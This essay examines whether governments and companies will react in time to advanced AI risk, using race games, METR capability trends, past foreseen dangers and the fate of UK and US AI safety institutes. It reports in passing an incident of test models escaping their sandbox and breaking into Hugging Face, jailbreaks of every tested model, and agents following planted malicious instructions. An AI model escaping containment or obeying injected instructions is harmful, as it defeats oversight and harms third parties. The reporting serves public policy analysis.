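Yudkowsky and Soares also describe how government and industry each expect the other to handle the problem. In Washington they often met policymakers who thought the companies had AI under control, while people in the industry regularly told them that regulation would fix the problem. They see Pichai's faith that humanity will rally as an especially bad case, since he runs one of the companies creating the risk. They think politicians make the opposite mistake when they talk about winning the AI race, because nobody can win a race to superintelligence if the technical problem is unsolved.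 They allow that the politicians may only mean better chatbots.

Institutions might fail because people expect somebody to act and nobody does, which is the reverse of sleepwalk bias. The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from its proponents' own conversations, with no count of how many people held each view. Companies can also reasonably do the engineering while governments enforce the rules, provided that each knows which jobs the other is leaving undone. Mistaken expectations should be easier to correct than conflicting interests, because a hearing where both had to describe their plans would expose the gaps.

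### Getting used to a trend

Gradual change gives people more time to react, but also more time to get used to it. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, using 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They compared the number of posts about weather in each county each week with how far the temperature departed from the local 1980s normal.

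People commented more on weather that was unusual for the place and season. But once the same unusual cold had returned for more than about five years in a row, they no longer commented on it more than on ordinary weather. They seemed to be comparing the weather with what they had experienced two to eight years earlier. They got used to unusual humid heat even faster, although the estimates for heat were less precise.

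One possible explanation was that people had adapted and the weather no longer bothered them. To check, the researchers measured the mood of posts that didn't mention weather. Extreme temperatures still made those posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so people apparently still minded the weather even though they had stopped remarking on it. The researchers then applied the moving baseline to climate projections for a high-emissions future. On average, 26 percent of years this century would seem cooler than expected, even as the country became much hotter.

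Something similar could happen with AI if people judged each new model against last year's and never thought about how far the technology had come. But comparing with the recent past hides slow change much better than fast change. If temperatures rise by 0.3 degrees a decade and people compare today with five years ago, the difference is only 0.15 degrees. An ability that doubles every seven months grows about 380-fold in five years. People may get used to software faster than to weather, though, and Moore and colleagues didn't measure this. Their counts also reflect what people find worth mentioning, which is different from what they want a government to do. Politicians can regulate AI without being surprised by it, though they may feel less pressure to do so if their voters aren't surprised either.

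### A race that nobody can leave alone

Companies and countries might understand the danger, believe each other's warnings and still go too fast. Suppose two AI companies, A and B, compete for a market worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one is fast, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. The risk of catastrophe is zero if both are careful, 20 percent if one is fast and 25 percent if both are fast. After a catastrophe, neither earns anything. A company that races alone can expect 80 percent of 90, or 72. Each cell below gives A's expected earnings, then B's.

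| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50, 50 | 8, 72 |
| A is fast | 72, 8 | 37.5, 37.5 |

Company A earns more by racing whatever B does. It earns 72 rather than 50 if B holds back, and 37.5 rather than 8 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race. Each earns 37.5 when both could have earned 50 by holding back, and everyone else faces a one-in-four chance of catastrophe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither company can do better by changing only its own choice.

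The optimists point out that company leaders share the danger, which changes the payoffs in the game. Suppose each company's leaders count a catastrophe as a loss of 200 because they would die too.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50, 50 | −32, 32 |
| A is fast | 32, −32 | −12.5, −12.5 |

Racing alone now brings 32, which is less than the 50 from being careful together, so two careful companies have no reason to speed up. But if B is already racing, A still does better by racing too, because B has already created most of the danger and holding back would only lose A its share of the market. The game has two equilibria, and the players can get stuck in the worse one. This is the kind of trap Yudkowsky stresses most. An agreement could get them out, and neither would want to break it as long as it could see that the other was complying.

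This all depends on how large the companies believe the risks are. If they think the risks are a tenth as large, 2 percent with one company racing and 2.5 percent with two, the payoff from racing alone is about 84 and the companies are again in a prisoner's dilemma.

Governments can also change the payoffs. In the first game, a fine of 30 for being fast would make caution the better choice whatever the other company does. A careful company would get 50 instead of 42 if the other company is careful, and 8 instead of 7.5 if it isn't. Narayanan and Kapoor say regulation did roughly this for steamboats and early aviation. Changing the payoffs is much harder between countries, because no authority can fine the United States or China.

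In *Kenneth Rogoff warns that the quest for AI dominance is driving governments* (2026), the economist Kenneth Rogoff says the United States and China are in an arms race that neither is willing to slow. His main example of neglected safety is an incident at OpenAI, where researchers lowered the safeguards on two models to test their hacking skills. The models escaped their sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a serious containment failure, but Rogoff doesn't show that competition with China caused it.

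Rogoff's better argument is that the United States gains little by hurrying if China can soon copy or steal every American breakthrough. In the first game, suppose quick copying means that a lone racer wins only 55 of the market instead of 90. It can then expect 44, less than the 50 it would get if both were careful. Rogoff concludes that lasting safety will take some international cooperation, as with nuclear arms control during the Cold War.

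### What a three-year delay costs

Institutions that avoid all these traps still need time to hire people, write rules and bring them into force. If an ability doubles every *D* months and the response lag is *L* months, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) before the response takes effect. With a lag of 36 months, an ability that doubles every 7 months grows about 35-fold, and one that doubles every 4 months grows 512-fold.

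METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of this kind. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

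| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 1.4-fold | 3.6-fold | 48-fold |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 1.6-fold | 7-fold | 330-fold |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 2-fold | 17-fold | 5,300-fold |

METR rounds the longest of these to 7 months, and the rounding alone accounts for the difference between 35-fold and 48-fold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling times changed by less than 10 percent. But a 10 percent error in the 131-day figure would put three-year growth anywhere from about 200-fold to 630-fold.

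METR estimates a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023, and about 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 32 months later. If a regulator had started writing safety tests for GPT-4 at its release and finished when Claude Opus 4.5 came out, it would have faced a model with a time horizon about 90 times as long.

A 90-fold increase in time horizon doesn't make a model 90 times as dangerous, and it may not represent a steady gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*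 that its tasks are tidier than most real work and that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the trend greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice. He compared extrapolations of METR's measure, the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time, with internal data from two companies. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. The gap was also growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If real work is the better guide to danger, a three-year lag matters less than the table suggests.

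Other evidence points toward faster progress. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused most of the speedup. Because of this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought their forecasts of fully automated AI research forward to 2027. At twice the old rate, a three-year lag allows as much progress as six years used to. Regulators may also be unable to tell exactly how fast AI is progressing. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

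Optimists can reply that institutions act faster when they're frightened. This is a strong reply, because with a doubling time of 131 days, cutting the lag from three years to one reduces growth during that lag from 330-fold to 7-fold. Many governments used emergency powers to close schools and borders within weeks in early 2020, and at that speed almost any of these trends would be manageable. Legislators can also shorten later delays by letting an agency update its tests without a new law each time.

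But emergency powers are better suited to stopping something than to inventing something. A president might be able to halt a training run in a day, but ordering researchers to solve alignment within days wouldn't make them able to do it. Someone also has to declare the emergency, and if officials disagree about whether a model is dangerous, they could spend most of the lag arguing before anyone uses the powers.

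### A half-alert society

More attention from governments could make things worse, at least for a while. A government may learn that the first country to build advanced AI could gain an enormous military and economic advantage before it learns that whoever builds it could lose control of it. That government would then want its companies to go faster.

An inattentive government still hears complaints about lost jobs, deepfakes and children's safety, and the resulting rules may slow AI down somewhat. Public fears far short of human extinction have slowed nuclear power, and genetically modified crops in Europe. Once officials see AI as a matter of national survival, they may give those complaints little weight and see China, rather than AI itself, as the threat. Only a fully alert government would conclude that even its own AI could destroy it, and try to get everyone to slow down.

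The second version of the race game shows how this could happen. Two careful players had no reason to speed up when the prize was 100 and each would lose 200 in a catastrophe. Now suppose they realize that the prize is worth 1,000, while their view of the danger stays the same. Racing alone brings 680 and being careful together brings 500, so both will race, and learning something true about AI will have made them more dangerous.

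In a widely read 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepted that AI could escape human control but still urged the United States to hurry to stay ahead of China. A precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. It failed because the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other, although both understood how destructive the bomb was.

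Concern for national security can lead to restraint as well as to a race. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited their defenses against each other's missiles, partly because each saw that building more defenses would provoke the other. A government could similarly come to see uncontrolled AI as a threat to its own security, no matter who builds it. Even a government only partly aware of the risk might do some good by making companies protect their models from theft.

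Nobody has measured whether danger rises and then falls as governments pay more attention, or how alert any government is now. Inattention is also risky, because rules that grow out of everyday complaints mostly cover products the public uses, and a company could follow them all while building much stronger models for its own use. Even advocates who worry about a half-alert government therefore have little to gain from keeping quiet, though they have reason to make sure that officials who hear about the military advantages of AI also hear that its makers could lose control of it.

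## What happened with earlier dangers that people saw coming?

Governments and companies had years of warning about several earlier dangers, and they used that time with very different results. The table compares five of these dangers. Pandemics appear twice because COVID-19 gave governments a second chance to prepare. The costs are rough estimates.

| Danger | Notice | Cost of acting | Who pays | What people did | Result |
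|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | More than six years of publicity | About $100 billion in the United States alone | Owners of computers | Checked and repaired software | Scattered faults, no disaster |
| Ozone loss | 13 years from first warning to treaty | Tens of billions of dollars | Chemical makers, their customers and richer governments | Phased out the chemicals responsible | Slow recovery |
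| Untested medicines | Four years from first reform bill to mass poisoning | Safety tests for each new drug | Drug companies and their customers | Required the tests by law | Over 100 deaths first, much safer drugs afterward |
| Climate change | About 60 years so far | Trillions of dollars | Almost everyone who uses energy | Signed treaties, subsidized clean energy | Emissions still high, forecasts of warming somewhat lower |
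| Pandemics, before 2020 | 17 years after SARS | Billions of dollars a year | Taxpayers | Wrote plans, stored few supplies | About 28 million excess deaths |
| Pandemics, since 2020 | Six years so far | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Taxpayers | Agreed on new health rules and most of a treaty | Not yet known |

### Dangers that people brought under control

The most successful international response protected the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy it. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, before anyone had firmly shown that CFCs caused the hole.

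DuPont, the largest producer, had fought regulation for years but came to support a treaty while it worked on substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a country couldn't easily profit by refusing to join. It took effect in 1989, almost 15 years after the first warning. Although the ozone layer could survive that delay, people might not survive a similar delay in responding to a technology that changes every few months.

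Conflict was less of an obstacle with Y2K, because an organization that ignored the problem would mostly hurt itself. Everyone also knew the date when the worst faults would appear, and the repairs were tedious but not especially hard.

Congress strengthened American drug law only after a disaster. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved the drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, without testing whether the mixture was safe. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No American law required a safety test, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir," which implied that it contained alcohol. A bill for a stronger drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. Congress passed the new law in June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths.

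The poisoning was a clear warning shot, a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could move people to prevent something worse. In this case it did. The deaths led quickly to the 1938 law, partly because reformers had already spent years on the bill. In 1960 an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey used that law to hold up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale.

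People pushed for each of these successes. Molina and Rowland argued publicly for a ban on CFCs, the consultant Peter de Jager spent much of the 1990s warning about Y2K, and FDA officials exhibited dangerous products that the old law allowed. So we can't tell from these cases how much institutions would have done unprompted.

Climate change came with the longest warning. Scientists warned President Lyndon Johnson about it in 1965, yet the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 percent since 1990. Each country pays the full cost of its own cuts, while most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations. Still, governments have partly responded to the danger. Subsidies helped make solar power and batteries cheap, and forecasts of warming by 2100 have fallen since the Paris Agreement of 2015, although they remain well above the agreement's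 targets.

### COVID-19 as a test of slow takeoff

Supporters of slow takeoff expect it to let people learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that the problem is serious. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna (2020) argued that COVID-19 offered all three advantages and that most institutions wasted them.

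Before COVID-19, governments had experience with SARS, a related disease that spread in 2002–2004. But some of the lessons didn't carry over, because people without symptoms could pass on COVID-19. Krakovna thought general AI might similarly differ from the weaker AI people had practiced on. Experts had also predicted a coronavirus outbreak for years, and Western countries had at least a month to watch the virus spread in China. Most still failed to stock up on protective equipment or build up testing. These measures were cheap and the risk was familiar, so their failure made Krakovna more pessimistic about a danger as unfamiliar as AI.

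People were also slow to agree on the danger. In March 2020 they were still comparing the virus to flu, and anyone who acted early risked looking hysterical. Krakovna expected the same with AI, where people might dismiss each advance as "not real AI" until very late. She concluded that unless institutions improved, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

Three years before his essay on society's response to AI, Matthew Barnett objected that the pandemic looked more like a fast takeoff than a slow one. The virus appeared suddenly, whereas in a slow takeoff AI would already be doing much of the world's work. AI's effects would be as obvious as those of cars, while people needed careful statistics to see that COVID-19 was worse than flu. Many also cared less about COVID-19 because it was a natural disease that mainly killed the old.

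Another commenter replied that pandemics were hardly new in 2020, after swine flu, bird flu and Ebola. Krakovna accepted part of Barnett's objection. She said she had first thought of the pandemic as a "medium" takeoff, lasting months, and suggested that governments' reactions in 2020 show how they might handle a medium takeoff, while their lack of preparation in the years before is more relevant to a slow one. That seems right, and it weakens the optimists' case, because governments did much less in the 17 years after SARS than in the spring of 2020.

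She also doubted that obvious effects would lead to agreement about the danger. She expected that if every home had a robot, some people would take the risks of general AI more seriously, and others would point out that their own robot wasn't trying to take over the world.

### Did institutions fail, or just run out of time?

Rohin Shah summarized Krakovna's post in his Alignment Newsletter and agreed that the response to COVID-19 could have been better. But he expected AI to differ from the pandemic, which had brought many new problems, because the underlying causes of misalignment would stay much the same as systems became stronger. A commenter objected that governments had failed at well-understood tasks too, and Shah conceded that this weakened his point.

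He also argued that people could keep a dangerous AI system from ever being deployed, but couldn't stop every new disease from emerging. Krakovna answered that people could at least make new outbreaks rarer by reducing contact with wild animals and improving laboratory security. Both are right, but governments had neglected pandemic prevention.

Shah's best argument was about time. Most institutions acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. This was too slow for the virus, but he expected a slow takeoff to give them years. Early in the pandemic, infections in many countries doubled every three or four days, so in 60 days they could grow 33,000-fold to a million-fold. METR estimates that AI time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. An ability growing at that rate increases only about 1.4-fold in 60 days.

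This comparison assumes that institutions would start responding as promptly as they did in 2020. If they reacted only when the damage was large, their delay might depend on how much the problem had grown rather than how many days had passed. The virus doubled 15 times in about two months, but an AI ability that doubled every 131 days would take more than five years to do the same. Shah himself noted that AI might never produce a single crisis that pushed everyone into acting quickly.

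In the same discussion, Shah said institutions worked well enough to keep the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80 percent, and probably below 50 percent. He based these upper bounds only on the claim that people could coordinate not to build powerful AI if alignment turned out to be impossible. The bounds are for an especially bad case and aren't his best estimates, so they don't conflict with his 2019 guess that AI had about a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. The claim about coordination is still bold, since countries would have to give up something much more valuable than CFCs and believe that their rivals had given it up too.

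### Weak planning, strong reactions

COVID-19 also produced some of the best evidence for sleepwalk bias. A June 2020 essay, *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, collected forecasts from earlier that year and found that many people had underestimated how strongly the public and governments would react. British behavioral scientists had been almost certain that people wouldn't obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than expected. On March 1, Wei Dai, who often writes about AI risk, predicted that the virus would eventually kill between 190 million and 760 million people. Cullinan (2026), in *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*, puts the actual toll at about 7 million official deaths and 28 million excess deaths. Dai's range was 7 to 27 times the higher count.

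Some of this pessimism was about the virus rather than how people would respond to it. Early data suggested that 10 to 20 percent of infected people would need hospital treatment, but a later estimate for Britain, given in the comments on the essay, was 2.3 percent. The essay points out that the high early figures can't explain every mistake. Forecasters were roughly right about how fast the virus could spread, and the hospitalization rate doesn't explain why they thought lockdowns were impossible.

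The essay argues that people have a strong short-term aversion to danger, even when they plan badly. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people stayed at home as cases rose and went out again as cases fell. In places without a consistent strategy, this kept R, the average number of people each infected person infects, at about 1. Lockdowns lowered R to between 0.6 and 0.8 in Europe and to 0.4 in Wuhan.

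Whether a strong reaction is enough depends on the danger. Suppose the public's reaction to a virus cuts transmission by three-quarters. If each infected person would normally infect three others, that number falls to 0.75 on average, and the outbreak shrinks. If each would normally infect eight, it falls only to two, and cases double with every round of infection.

The essay imagines a similar course for AI. Most people ignore the warnings and the smaller disasters for a couple of years, then everyone suddenly panics and governments ban AI development, either just in time or just too late. Schubert agreed in a comment that people often underestimate how others will respond to a disaster, a tendency he had called sleepwalk bias. The essay's author replied that they seemed to have reached the idea independently. Schubert also quoted an economist friend who predicted on March 9, 2020, that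 most rich countries would avoid very high mortality, but only through drastic measures.

One commenter offered a simpler explanation for the strong reaction. Staying at home protected the people who did it as well as others, so they didn't need to be public-spirited to do it. That would also explain why governments did so little in January and February. Refusing to use a chatbot doesn't protect anyone from an AI takeover, so the instinct to protect oneself would help only if frightened people turned to politics.

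A late ban might also achieve less than a lockdown. Another commenter warned that by the time people panicked, developers might need only one or two tenfold increases in computing power to reach superintelligence, and better algorithms could soon provide an equivalent gain. Lockdowns gave researchers time to develop vaccines, which were ready within a year partly because of decades of earlier work. A pause in AI would be much more useful if alignment researchers were already close to a solution.

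### What governments learned

Krakovna revisited her post after the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021 and still broadly agreed with it. Britain had delayed its lockdown against an earlier variant because politicians didn't want to "cancel Christmas," though they knew early lockdowns worked better. Canada and Britain had banned travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading in both countries. She also knew of no major new effort to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though COVID-19 might have come from a laboratory. But she believed governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions get better with practice, at least at handling dangers similar to those they've already faced.

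Another reassessment, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, draws on the whole pandemic. It predicts a middling response to AI, with imperfect fixes, bitter political division and plenty of misinformation, but neither a well-run ban nor the worst outcome. A reader pointed out that if AI is dangerous enough, a middling response could end in extinction, so knowing that institutions are mediocre isn't enough to predict whether we survive.

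Preparation for the next pandemic has been slow. Countries amended the international health regulations in 2024 and adopted a World Health Organization (WHO) pandemic agreement in 2025. But Cullinan reports that an eighth round of talks ended in September 2026 without a deal on the agreement's last part, which covers how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits that come from them. The United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), a draft for a meeting of world leaders that month, describes the world as "still insufficiently prepared." In October, Sassmannshausen reported in *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge* (2026) that health officials and drug company executives were urging governments to treat preparedness as national security instead of optional health spending.

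Governments that prepare may still prepare for the wrong things. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in the world for pandemic preparedness. Cullinan describes the United States as the developed country worst affected by Covid-19 in a 20-country study by the PRIME Commission, a group of experts convened by the National University of Singapore and *The Lancet*. The commission found that many governments had relied on technical plans that ignored how people lived. For example, someone in a crowded apartment can't isolate, and Indonesians without a national ID number couldn't get vaccinated.

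People also forget past disasters. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord said that people learn from a disaster only while the memory is still painful, usually for a couple of election cycles and sometimes for generations. This makes once-a-century events especially hard to prepare for. AI may be easier to prepare for in this respect, because new models or failures appear every few months.

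### Failing to notice and failing to act

*Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary on AI governance from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, separates failures to detect a danger from failures to act on it. The Morris worm of 1988 is an example of failure to detect. A graduate student's program spread out of control and stopped about a tenth of the early internet in under 24 hours. Nobody was watching for such an event, and the US Defense Department's research agency then created the first computer emergency team in response. Gene editing is an example of failure to act. Scientists had agreed that nobody should yet edit the genes of human embryos meant for pregnancy, but they had no binding rules. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of edited babies, and China made this a crime only afterward.

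Climate change is now mostly a failure to act. COVID-19 was partly a failure to detect the danger and partly a failure to act, since doctors didn't at first know how the virus spread, but governments didn't need to know that to buy masks years earlier. More monitoring would help with a failure of detection, but it would do little when a government already knows about the danger and has no reason to stop it.

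Schubert's five conditions for sleepwalking cover both problems. The table applies them to the situation before each main response.

| Danger | Too fast | Uncertain or hidden | Not vivid | Conflict or free-riding | Harder than expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | No | Partly | No | Little | No |
| Ozone loss | No | Partly | Not after 1985 | Yes, but the treaty reduced it | No |
| Untested medicines | For the first victims | Until people died | Not after 1937 | Some industry opposition | No |
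| Climate change | No | At first | For many voters | Yes | Partly |
| Pandemics, before 2020 | Once an outbreak began | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Climate change and pandemics meet more of the conditions than the three successes do, as Schubert would expect. This supports his list only weakly, because he had climate change in mind when he wrote it, and anyone who fills in the table today already knows how each case turned out.

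### Why the cases don't settle the argument

Conclusions about how well institutions handle foreseen dangers can depend on which cases are chosen. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compared AI with various groups of past events to get a starting estimate of the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2070. The estimate ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the groups and how he combined them. Similarly, a list made up of ozone, Y2K and drug safety gives more reason to trust institutions than one made up of climate change, COVID-19 and the First World War.

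Disasters that people avert early may leave no trace. If an engineer strengthens a bridge before anyone outside the company hears about the weakness, no historian will count it as a success. Including such cases would make society look better at handling foreseen dangers than the famous cases suggest.

Other omissions make the historical record look too good. Survivors write the history of a disaster, and people born later may not notice what they have lost. Few Americans today miss the chestnut forests that a blight destroyed in the first half of the twentieth century. Human extinction would have left nobody to record it, so humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence than it seems.

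In an interview quoted in *Coronavirus as a test-run*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg suggested a way to look for this effect in the history of nuclear weapons. If close calls at the height of the Cold War had usually led to human extinction, anyone still alive would probably look back on few close calls in those years. In fact, there were more close calls when there were more warheads. Sandberg found this "weirdly reassuring" because it suggests that people usually stop at the last moment. But this is an indirect argument from a small number of incidents, and even a nuclear war that left survivors would have been a catastrophe.

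Successful prevention can also look like a false alarm. Sandberg (2020), in *Pandemic ethics*, noted that Y2K caused real faults despite the repairs. Spy satellites stopped working, systems at Japanese nuclear plants malfunctioned, and more than 150 pregnant women got wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. Many people still remember Y2K as hype. Sandberg expected that if distancing worked against COVID-19, people would likewise decide that the disease had never been serious. He also expected them to blame their leaders for wrecking the economy whether distancing worked or not.

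When people make repairs after a warning and no disaster follows, we learn little about whether the danger was real. Suppose there is an even chance that the danger is real, and that repairs prevent a real disaster 80 percent of the time. If no disaster happens, the chance that the danger was real falls only from 50 percent to 44 percent. We would learn more from a country that made no repairs. If a real danger would have caused a disaster there 90 percent of the time and none occurred, the chance falls from 50 percent to 9 percent.

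Skeptics about Y2K point out that Italy and South Korea prepared much less than the United States and had few serious problems. But these countries depended less on old computer systems, and they could use software that companies elsewhere had already repaired. They could also fix small faults as they appeared. The repairs probably prevented a lot of disruption, but nobody knows whether they prevented a catastrophe.

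### A fairer test

The commenter who proposed a representative sample of past warnings had the right idea. Researchers could collect every warning of a major disaster from a fixed source, such as all of a legislature's hearings between 1950 and 2000, before looking up what happened. For each warning, they would record how likely the speaker thought the disaster was, how much preventive action the speaker expected, and what the speaker thought would happen without it. Experts who didn't know the study's aim could then judge whether the danger was real, how much people did about it, and whether their actions made a difference.

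Counting the disasters that never happened would misstate how well society handles real dangers, because the count would include false alarms and could miss dangers averted early. Suppose the sample contains 100 warnings, of which 50 were false alarms, and people averted 20 of the 50 real dangers. Counting all 70 disasters that didn't happen as successes gives a success rate of 70 percent, but the true rate is 40 percent. If the sample also missed 30 real dangers that specialists dealt with so early that no legislature held a hearing, the true rate would rise to 50 out of 80, or about 63 percent. To find such cases, the researchers would also need sources such as engineering records and insurers' files.

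Even the true success rate wouldn't measure sleepwalk bias, which is a mistake about how people will respond. If people averted 40 percent of the real dangers, speakers who had expected 20 percent were too pessimistic, and those who had expected 60 percent were too optimistic. Such a study would be difficult in large part because many speakers never said what response they expected.

### Which cases AI resembles

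AI has some of the features that helped with ozone. A small number of companies build frontier models, and they depend on a few makers of advanced chips, so governments know whom to regulate. Many everyday harms from AI resemble the poisonings of 1937 because they have identifiable victims and involve a product that someone can withdraw. As with Y2K, companies have their own reasons to fix failures that would hurt them or drive away customers.

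The danger of losing control of AI has less in common with the successes. It has no fixed date, experts disagree about whether it's real, and nobody knows how hard the technical problem will be. CFC makers could sell substitutes that did nearly the same job, but a company that gives up the most powerful AI has no safe substitute that is equally powerful. Countries also fear that their rivals will go ahead, so conflict could obstruct action at least as much as it has on climate change.

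Drug regulation improved after a mistake that killed about 100 people. The same could happen with AI if the early failures are small and easy to understand, and if somebody has workable rules ready. But learning from failures would not help if the first serious one is too large to recover from.

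## What became of the government AI safety institutes?

In the first week of November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The British institute now briefs the prime minister directly and has about eight times as much money as the American one, which has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Neither institute has ever had the legal power to demand a model for testing or block its release.

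### How they began

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, launched the British institute at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It replaced a task force that his government had set up earlier that year with £100 million. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said the government didn't want to rely on AI companies because their safety research followed no common standard and only a government could run some national security tests, which draw on very sensitive knowledge. It also said officials had to understand AI better before they could write good rules. The institute would do research rather than regulate, so it could test only the models that companies chose to share.

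Then-Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute, which became part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress gave it $10 million. It also relied on voluntary agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024.

Both institutes hired from the AI risk community. Paul Christiano, who proposed the economic test for slow takeoff, became head of AI safety at the American institute. Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate as an alignment method, went to lead research at the British one. Governments paid for the institutes, but the institutes' work is a poor measure of how governments respond to AI risk unprompted, because people who already feared a catastrophe did so much of it.

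Politico reported in April 2024 that several of the companies that had promised access at Bletchley still weren't letting the British institute test models before release. The institute published its first results that May, on five models it didn't name. Simple tricks got past the safeguards of all five. Some answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhDs, though none could plan and carry out complicated tasks alone. Later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before the companies released them. They published the results, including the finding that publicly known tricks usually got past Claude's safeguards.

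### Dropping the word "safety"

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse and closer ties to the defense ministry's science laboratory. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute criticized the turn toward defense, arguing that frontier models have security weaknesses and could endanger the country that relies on them.

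Others worried that the institute would now study only what bad people might do with AI. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, the Center for AI Policy compared this to checking an airplane's pilot but not the airplane. The center didn't object to the name, as long as the work still covered faults in the AI systems. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Parliament that the risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the country must not ignore them.

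The institute's later work mostly supports Kyle's claim. It started a fund for alignment research in July 2025, and that December its *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on tests of more than 30 models. Testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, but doing so was getting harder. Bypassing the safeguards on biological weapons took about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute released a test, in five languages, of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. It also published some of its evaluation software, which other testers can use without permission.

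The American institute changed more. Its first director left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept testing AI models but paid more attention to foreign competitors. That September it reported that AI agents built on the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks as agents built on American frontier models. The finding was useful to anyone choosing a model, but it also suited an administration that wanted American AI to win.

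### The American center in 2026

The Commerce Department hired a new director for the center in April 2026 and fired him within days. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The head of the center's parent institute has since also served as its acting director.

In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But by August, members of Congress were asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. By then, OpenAI, whose models the center tests, had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

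The president thought AI had a branding problem and told federal agencies to call it "Super Intelligence" instead (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). By mid-October CAISI had been renamed again, to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

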